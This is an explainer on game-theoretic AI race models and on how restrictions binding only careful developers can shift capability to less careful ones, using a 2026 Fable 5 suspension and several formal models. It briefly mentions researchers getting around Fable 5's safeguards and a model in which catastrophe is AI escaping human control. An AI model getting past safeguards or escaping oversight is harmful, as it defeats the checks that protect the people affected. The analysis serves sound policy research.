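# AI race models and the risk of shifting capability to the least careful developer

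## The problem: what happens when only the careful are held back

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which several AI developers choose between speed and care, and being first brings an advantage. Care means testing a system before release, guarding it against misuse and holding it back if the tests go badly, all of which takes time and money. Researchers use these models to work out how careful developers will be when they compete. The answer matters for policy because most restrictions bind only some developers, such as those in one country or those that signed a pledge. A restriction here is any law, licence, access limit or voluntary pledge that makes some developers do less or go slower. If developers outside a restriction take over work that those inside it give up, and do it less carefully, total risk can rise even when everyone bound by the restriction obeys it.

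A case from June 2026 illustrates most of this problem. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use with heavy safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own employees. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026; Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order after eighteen days.

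Within days of the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned study, measured traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer picks. It found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later, and that Z.ai's share rose from zero to 6.7%.

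Some of that shift was probably displacement, but GLM-5.2 was new and cheap, and would have won customers even with Fable 5 still on sale. The combined share of the five Chinese developers in the study's table fell slightly over those two weeks, from 67.6% to 65.8%, so Z.ai may have taken as much from other Chinese developers as from Anthropic. Users were also already moving away from American models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together fell from 55% of OpenRouter usage in January to 33% in June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, and in the weekly table they were already at 33% the week before Fable 5 came out. Price explains a good deal of this. A million tokens (word fragments) of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door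 open for open-source AI*. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) also describes American firms switching to save money.

The order's effect on total risk is harder to judge. It took a very capable model off the market, and Anthropic used the time to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. But Anthropic also found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, the shutdown denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, though it named the models, so others could check. Anyone who switched to a downloaded model was no longer subject to Anthropic's filters and monitoring. Most of those people presumably wanted help with ordinary programming,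 and their switch barely increased the risk of catastrophe. The few who wanted something worse matter far more, but traffic figures don't distinguish them from the rest.

### Three routes of displacement

The June case mainly shows users switching supplier, which is the quickest way to undermine a restriction. Switching takes days and needs no new research, but customers can only move to models that rivals already have. Gordon reports that DeepSeek estimated it was three to six months behind the best models, so a customer who left Fable 5 for a Chinese model got only part of Fable 5's capability.

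Staff and investment can move too. The order locked Anthropic's foreign researchers out of their own company's best models, which gave them a reason to look for other jobs, but eighteen days was too short for many to act on it. The worry is usually about lasting rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models, and listed among its uncertainties that the rules could backfire if companies moved to places with lighter ones. It suggested applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction may use, wherever the developer is based. Users rarely move countries to use a model, so a company that wants their money would have to comply from abroad. This seems to work well for companies that sell access, but less well for open-weight models, which people can download without paying the developer.

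Companies have made the same point in their own interest. OpenAI warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would move AI development to countries with minimal oversight, and industry testimony often predicts that founders and firms will leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects these statements to dispute them, and treats the claim that safety oversight slows development prohibitively as an unproven assumption. Firms can also avoid regulation without relocating. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes regulated firms shifting functions to other organisations, or replacing a regulated practice with a related but less visible one, so that the harm recurs in another form.

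The last way capability can shift doesn't require anyone to move. The leader slows down, and a follower, meaning any developer or country behind the most capable one, continues at its old pace and overtakes it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and that governments face a similar trade-off when they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures. Overtaking takes months or years, but its effects may be the largest of any route, because the follower then decides how the most capable system is tested and released.

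These routes reinforce one another. Customers who switch bring revenue, which pays for researchers and computing power that help a follower catch up. So a restriction that appears to shift very little capability to rivals in its first month may shift much more by its third year. The effect can also reverse if customers return once the restriction ends or the rival disappoints them.

### How a race wears down care

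This would matter little if the unrestricted developers were just as careful. A small game with invented numbers is the easiest way to see why they, or anyone in a close race, might be less careful. The game is related to a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, but is much simpler.

Two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 to whoever finishes first. The loser gets nothing, and its system never reaches the public. Each can test thoroughly or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins nine times in ten. A developer's safety level is the probability that its system, if built, causes no disaster. Here it is 1 after thorough testing and 0.9 after rushing, and a disaster wipes out the winnings.

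If both test, each can expect 50. But if B tests, A can expect 81 by hurrying (0.9 × 0.9 × 100). If B hurries, A can expect 45 by hurrying and 10 by testing. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hurry, without either having to be reckless or stupid. Each then expects 45 instead of 50, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

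Now suppose a law requires only A to test. B still hurries and wins nine times in ten, so the chance of disaster is 9%. The law has cut A's chance of winning from 50% to 10% and lowered the risk by only one percentage point. Suppose also that B is less careful than A, and its hurried system fails one time in five. Without the law, both hurry, each wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is 15%. With the law, it rises to 18% because the worse developer is more likely to win. A law binding both would have reduced the risk to zero.

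| Who must test | Chance of disaster if B's hurried system fails 1 time in 10 | Chance of disaster if B's hurried system fails 1 time in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 15% |
| Only A | 9% | 18% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The perverse result depends on how much hurrying helps. If the developer that hurried won only seven times in ten, the law on A alone would lower the risk from 15% to 14% when A races the sloppier B. Speed may not help enough in AI to produce the perverse result. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) rely on at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but they concede that it may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they do better. A real race may also have no finish line. Developers may just keep trying to stay ahead of each other, which still rewards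 speed if the gap between them is small.

The game understates the harm from a disaster, because the winner loses only its winnings and people outside the race aren't counted. One anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, argued that developers stand to keep the profits from very powerful AI while others bear most of the harm, and that no court would hold them liable after an extinction. The same expert added that developers' employees are exposed to the recklessness of every rival firm. Under the one-sided law, A's staff are in this position, because B's system is the one likely to hurt them, however thoroughly they test their own.

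### Counting what moves and how dangerous it becomes

Outside a toy game, developers don't win or lose all at once, and risk builds up as systems grow more capable and more people use them. The usual measure of this risk is the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster occurs, per month or per unit of capability, given that it has not yet happened. A safety level of 0.9 means that a developer's system has a 90% chance of turning out harmless. The hazard is more useful for analyzing a restriction that lasts some months and then ends, because it measures how fast the danger accumulates while the system is being built or used.

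Two more quantities describe a restriction's effect. The displacement fraction is the share of the restricted capability that reappears at unrestricted developers. The safety differential is the unrestricted developers' hazard per unit of capability divided by that of the restricted developers. A differential of 1 means the two groups are equally careful, and a differential of 5 means the same capability is five times as dangerous when unrestricted developers have it.

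Suppose a restriction removes 100 units of capability from careful developers, 30 of them reappear elsewhere, and the differential is 2, so each displaced unit is twice as hazardous. The restriction removes 100 units of hazard and adds back 60, so total hazard falls. If 60 units of capability had reappeared, they would have added 120 units of hazard, and the total would have risen. The break-even displacement is 50 units, where total hazard stays the same. This calculation holds only if the developers' hazards add up, and they may not. If any one careless developer can cause a particular harm, restricting the careful ones does little to reduce it.

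The OpenRouter figures from June are only loose evidence about the displacement fraction, because they count tokens rather than capability and cover a single platform. They provide no evidence about the safety differential. There are reasons to think a Chinese open-weight model is somewhat more dangerous per unit than a closed American one, since its developer can't switch it off, monitor how people use it or withdraw it after discovering a problem. These reasons suggest a differential above 1, but they don't show that it is as high as several times. Whether a modest leak is tolerable depends on the size of that differential.

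People also disagree about whether restrictions are the right tool. Supporters of licences and export controls want to limit who gets dangerous capabilities, while Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues favour strengthening society's defences against them. One advantage of defences is that they can work no matter who built the system used in an attack. Anderljung and colleagues argue for regulating developers, but they grant that if millions of actors could build such models, more of the effort should go into regulating how the models are used and protecting against dangerous uses.

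However, defences take time to build, and governments are already restricting particular developers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, in the same weeks as the order against Anthropic, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The practical question for any such restriction is how much capability would have to shift, and to how careless a developer, to cancel its benefit.

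## How safety falls as teams and enmity increase

How careful a developer is depends partly on the race it is in. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care rational developers would take if the first to build a very powerful AI gained far more than the rest. The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, and researchers still build more complicated models on it. The original is simple enough to solve by hand, which makes it easy to see which assumptions its conclusions depend on.

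### The rules of the race

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first such AI. Each has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions and certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

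A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high because the teams are old enemies or because the loser ends up badly off. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) suggests that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

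Enmity (e) in the 2013 model measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with disaster, so a team that dreads disaster enough has low enmity even towards a bitter rival. For example, suppose a state gets nothing if its rival wins safely, and would lose four times as much from a catastrophe as it would gain from a safe win. Its enmity is 0.2. A low e therefore already expresses much the same preference that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents as a departure from the 2013 model, which is that the loss from a catastrophe can exceed the gain from a safe win.

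The number µ measures how much capability matters relative to caution. At µ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. At µ = 6, the range of capability is six times as large, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins. When µ is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on who skips the most precautions, and teams take almost none.

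The model makes two simplifications that matter a lot later on. First, only the winner's safety counts, so a reckless team that loses does no direct harm, whereas under other rules the losers' systems can cause disasters too. Second, capabilities are fixed from the start, although some later models deal with how firms use their resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one such model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

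### When no team knows how capable it is

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. The simplest is that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this fitted AI research at the time fairly well, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

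All the teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth the difference, es, and the cut gains it εes/µ. The cost is that its system is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. The team keeps cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when es/µ = 1/n. That gives

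s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once teams reach full safety.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. However many rivals a team has, a given cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount. But a team with more rivals is less likely to win, and the danger of its own system matters to it only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful. All five would be better off if they agreed to take full precautions, because each would then have a 20% chance of a successful project, compared with 4% in the race. But any team that kept to such an agreement while the others cheated would almost certainly lose.

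Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to 60% with five teams and to zero with two. The formula depends only on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so halving either has the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing both by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Sharing the winnings also lowers enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model so that every firm pledges to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If firms start with an enmity of 1 and pledge half the prize to causes that they all value as much as their own profits, their effective enmity falls to 0.5. With five teams and µ = 1, that would again cut the risk from 80% to 60%. The pledge has no effect if firms consider the donations worthless, and the winner may be powerful enough to refuse to honour it.

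### When each team knows its own capability

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', and can choose its level of safety based on x. In equilibrium a more capable team still gets a higher score, so a team wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The derivation is the same kind of bargain as before. Try a rule under which safety is a constant fraction k of capability, so that s = kx and the score is (1 − k)x. A cut of ε then lets a team overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) greater than its own. Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/((1 − k)µⁿ⁻¹), and each extra win is worth es, which is now ekx. The cost is ε times the chance that it would have won anyway, or ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling leaves ek(n − 1) = 1 − k. Solving for k gives

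s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, safety is half of capability. A weak team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1, and a strong one with 0.9 chooses 0.45.

To find the risk, average the winner's safety over every capability the winner might have. The winner is the most capable of n teams, so the probability density of its capability is nxⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ. If µ is less than en − e + 1, no team reaches full safety, and the average is the integral from 0 to µ of x/(en − e + 1) times nxⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ. The integral comes to nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), so the risk is

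1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)),

where n multiplies µ and is not an exponent. If µ is larger, the most capable teams take full precautions and only teams below en − e + 1 take any risk. The risk of disaster is then (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ), where n really is an exponent.

This second formula produces an exception to the rule that more teams are more dangerous. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Each team is less careful when it has more rivals. With two teams, only those with capability below 1.5 cut corners, while with five, everyone below 3 does. But the most capable team wins, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. The chance that the winner cuts corners is 6.3% with two teams and 3.1% with five, and a winner that cuts corners also tends to be closer to full safety when there are five teams. At this level of enmity, going from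 two teams to five lowers the risk only when µ exceeds about 3.8, and raises it below that.

Nobody has tested how the number of teams affects safety among real developers. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a different race game in groups of three to five, and unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with group size. But this is weak evidence about how companies behave, because models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated their potential gains.

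### When every team knows who is ahead

If all capabilities are public, the contest comes down to the best two teams. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The best it can get by overtaking is therefore just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay if s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words if s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting its rival to overtake, so it chooses

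s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is at least e. The leader can afford exactly as much care as its lead pays for.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who generalised the model, also give the second team's choice, which is (1 − e) times the leader's safety. If the lead is less than e, this makes the two teams' scores equal, so the leader can't take any more care without losing. At maximum enmity the second team takes no precautions. Its system never gets built, so its recklessness doesn't directly cause a disaster, but the threat of losing to it keeps the leader's safety down.

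The average gap between the best two teams is µ/(n + 1), so extra teams make close finishes more common. If µ is less than e, the overall risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). For larger µ, the risk is higher than this by (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), because a lead greater than e can't raise safety above 1. Adding teams always increases the risk in this case, unlike in the private case.

| µ | Enmity | Teams | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
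|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

### Why information can raise the risk

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. A team that knows nothing has to assume it is average, with a fair chance of winning, so it has something to lose by building a dangerous system. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it has little to lose by cutting corners, and doing so pushes slightly stronger teams to do the same.

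Learning rivals' capabilities as well as one's own can make the race safer or more dangerous. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. Public information is therefore much more dangerous when µ is high. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer, because a clear leader knows it has no strong rival to guard against. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share what they know when both are low and keep it to themselves when capability matters more or enmity is higher, though they warned that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

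This advice depends heavily on assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a better score only makes winning more likely. They found that public information is riskier than private information only if a small lead in score makes winning likely enough. For one set of values (e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44), the two are equally risky when a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a team with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. If luck matters more than that, public information is safer.

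They also give historical examples in each direction. The American government learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried its own satellite programme. Secrecy sped up the race for long-range missiles, because the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built quickly in response. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A few cases picked to illustrate a model can't establish how often either happens, but the missile race is a good reason not to treat secrecy as the cautious default.

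The 2013 model is also limited because each team makes a single choice, so it cannot watch a rival and react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop at any time, and finds that both may race until disaster is certain if news of a stop travels too slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. These findings are consistent with the earlier result that knowing a rival's strength may tempt a team to cut corners, because they concern whether a team can see that its rival has slowed down, which makes it safer to slow down too.

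### Handicapping the leader

A restriction that slows only the leader works like a handicap, reducing the leader's capability but not the rival's. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss restrictions, so the calculation below isn't theirs, but it uses only their public-information formula. In this example, there are two teams, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. Without a handicap, the leader's safety level is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the risk is 20%.

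| Handicap on the leader | Who is then ahead | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original leader, by 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | Original leader, by 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | Neither | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | Rival, by 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | Rival, by 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | Rival, by 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

If full precautions would delay a developer by a year, the original lead is about five months, in line with DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag, and a handicap of 0.2 is a delay of about ten weeks. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how long full precautions would really delay a developer.

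The risk depends on the size of the gap, regardless of who is ahead. Handicapping the leader by less than twice its original lead narrows the gap and raises the risk, which is highest when the handicap produces an exact tie. A large enough handicap ends the race, because the original leader can no longer catch up and the rival can take full precautions.

A 100% risk at a tie is hard to believe, and it comes from the assumption that the smallest advantage decides the race. If the model includes enough luck that an advantage of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, the risk for the same two teams is about 12% without a handicap, 28% with a handicap of 0.2 and 33% at a tie. Narrowing the lead still more than doubles the risk, so the direction of the result holds even with a good deal of luck, though the numbers are much less extreme.

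A law that requires care from the leader alone can backfire too. In the version without luck, suppose the leader must take full precautions. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.6, which is better for it than the 0.5 it would get by letting the leader win safely. So it overtakes the leader, and the risk doubles from 20% to 40%. If the original lead were more than 0.5, the law would make no difference, because the leader would take full precautions anyway.

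Roussel and colleagues describe a leader that puts itself in a similar position by choice. In their model, each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for maximum safety. Under some conditions, a leader that fears catastrophe pauses, while the state behind it sees a small chance to overtake and races. The gap can have a different effect in models that follow a race over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite one, by Stafford and colleagues, in which a larger gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. So the handicap table is a reason to worry about close races, but it does not show that a big lead is always safe.

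Neither team's values change anywhere in that table. Without a handicap, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the rival chooses 0.4, so the rival's system would be three times as likely to cause a disaster if it were built. With a handicap of 0.8, the teams swap both positions and safety levels. In this model, a team is careless because it is behind, and it would choose more safety if it had a comfortable lead. If a real developer is also careless mostly because it is behind, the safety differential observed today between restricted and unrestricted developers would shrink or even reverse once that developer was ahead.

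Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people were paired up to play a race lasting at least five rounds. Each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. Players' separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option. The most reliable predictor was whether their opponent had just chosen it, and players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more.

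These patterns come from exploratory analyses made after the experiment's planned comparisons found nothing, and the effect of falling behind was statistically fragile. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment didn't reproduce a disaster that everyone shares. Players whose first choice was unsafe tended to keep making unsafe choices, so some of the difference in care between people, and presumably between companies, existed before the race started.

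## Later models: when more developers or more resources raise risk

The teams in the 2013 model choose only how careful to be. Real developers also choose how to spend money and computing power, and whether to release a product now or test it longer. Newer models add these choices. Most support the claim that more developers mean more danger, but at least one contradicts it.

### Dividing scarce resources

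*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

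The model also has a critical market size, above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms but they race anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winner gains 100 from safe AGI, the losers gain nothing, and every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, reaching AGI first is worth 20 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300). At 30% it is worth −20. But a firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it can expect −90 if one of them reaches AGI first, and it would rather win. In this example the break-even risk is 25%, and the critical market size is the number of firms at which competition raises the risk to that level.

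Dziuda gives the same reason for racing in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. The article suggests that this explains why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. This may be right, but they could also believe the risk is low enough to be worth taking, so their behaviour is weak evidence for the model.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer on arrival if the industry is below the critical market size, but more dangerous if it is above that size. Limiting every firm's computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but it would raise the risk on arrival in an industry with few firms and lower it in a crowded one. This is probably because firms in a crowded industry expect AGI to be bad for them, so they have a motive to hold back and delay it. That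 motive weakens when all their rivals get more resources, since AGI will then come soon anyway. Firms in a small industry want AGI soon, and extra resources let them get it while sacrificing less safety.

It's hard to tell which side of the threshold today's industry is on, because that depends on how bad firms think a catastrophe would be for them. In the example above, firms that put their loss at 900 instead of 300 would break even at a risk of 10%. This uncertainty is a serious problem for using the result to set policy.

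### Racing through the takeoff period

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models a race between AI labs during a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between making its AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, 50% goes to capability, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the duration and the risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations rather than estimates.

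The catastrophe in this model is AI that escapes human control. The second half of the increase in capability takes only about three months at full speed but accounts for three quarters of the hazard. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. If labs slow down, they know more about safety when they reach each stage, but they also spend longer there with a dangerous system in use. If safety research taught them nothing, slowing down would only add to the risk.

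Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period. (A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) With these inputs, V is higher in faster races. A lab accepts another month of delay only if V exceeds a level Gan calls the lab's hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

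To find the hurdle, take N identical labs and suppose one of them speeds up enough to finish slightly earlier. Each lab's system carries 1/N of the industry's hazard, so total hazard rises by V/N for each month saved. The lab gains in two ways. It gets its money sooner, which is worth r a month, where r is the discount rate. It also has better odds of winning the prize, which is commercial leadership. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against any one rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much an early finish helps. For a lab that starts level with the others, this raises the chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N² a month. As a proportion of everything the lab expects to receive, the gain is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the total that all the labs have at stake. The lab stops speeding up when cost equals gain:

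V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle,

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, which limits every lab equally, all the labs finish together, so none improves its odds by hurrying. The industry as a whole then takes all of the hazard into account, and its hurdle is r, or 0.25% a month.

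| | Hurdle (a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under the best common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The four labs are at the ceiling, because 5% of computing power always goes to safety. The common rule in the last row maximises the labs' joint payoff, and one lab slowing down alone achieves much less.

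Competition for the prize and the labs' disregard for most of the hazard they create reinforce each other. If finishing early didn't improve a lab's odds, three labs would devote 0.33% of their computing power to capability and the risk would be 12%. If the competition remained but each lab counted all the hazard from its own system, they would devote 3.1% and the risk would be 33%. Better safety research makes speed less dangerous, which encourages labs to go faster and offsets part of the benefit. If labs learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But racing labs would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

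The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. Gan set κ so that three labs would choose to spend exactly 50%, so the speed of the three-lab race is an assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed, because labs would go faster even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though those figures aren't conditional on such a fast takeoff.

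### What a new lab adds to the danger

Part of the increase in the hurdle comes from the odd assumption that total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so each of four labs has a less dangerous system than each of three. Gan also works out the case in which each lab's system has a fixed hazard. By that formula, the hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four. A fourth lab makes the others slow down a little, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs have at stake. But it also adds another dangerous system, and total risk still rises with each lab added, from one up to five.

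If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the race in this model would end. The labs would share one frontier, so none could improve its odds by hurrying, and each lab's research would bring every lab's finish forward. A lab would then weigh the whole industry's hazard against the whole industry's delay, as it would under a common rule, and the hurdle would fall to r.

Real labs publish more slowly and less completely than the model assumes. A lab that publishes late keeps its head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals who read the findings and people who would use published capabilities to do harm. Leaving out misuse seems especially serious, since open release makes it harder to stop. The result is better understood as an explanation of why labs race than as a case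 for publishing everything.

Publishing a discovery can help a laggard catch up, whereas revealing the standings only lets it know how far behind it is. Revealing the standings is riskier than keeping them secret only if a developer with a small lead usually wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such a developer to usually win when the new technology refines an existing one, but to win much less often when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Revealing the standings is therefore more dangerous if AI advances mainly through larger versions of known designs than if it advances through unexpected discoveries.

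### When more rivals mean more care

Polborn, one of the economists behind the critical market size, had earlier found that extra competitors can make a race safer. In the model from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every developer can finish and use its system. Looser restrictions make a system more powerful, but a catastrophe kills everyone if any developer loosens them past an unknown limit, so the overall risk depends on the most reckless developer.

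In equilibrium, all developers are equally reckless, because one that was more careful than the worst would lose ground without making anybody safer. A developer that was more reckless than the others would bear the full harm from the added danger, and that harm hardly depends on how many rivals it has. Its gain shrinks as the field grows, because a slightly stronger system is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the harm a developer expects to suffer from cutting corners shrinks as the field grows.

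For the case where risk rises in proportion to recklessness, Polborn derives the chance of catastrophe as

1/(1 + N²(1 + v/N)/((N − 1)αv)).

Here v is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, both measured relative to surviving but losing the race, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the more powerful system. If v is 0.1 and α is 30, the risk is 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. So developers who fear catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win can still take large risks, although in this example the risk falls as the number of developers rises.

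The result holds only if v is at most 1, equivalent to an enmity of 0.5 or less in the 2013 model. If v is 10, recklessness rises with the number of developers up to four, then falls. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because being careful is pointless if another developer is completely reckless. Polborn compares the safest equilibrium at each number of developers, but ten developers would probably find it harder than two to settle on the safest one.

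Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which overall safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. They find that the more the loser's precautions count, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then a public good and each side can rely partly on the other to provide it.

### When safety rules cost more than they save

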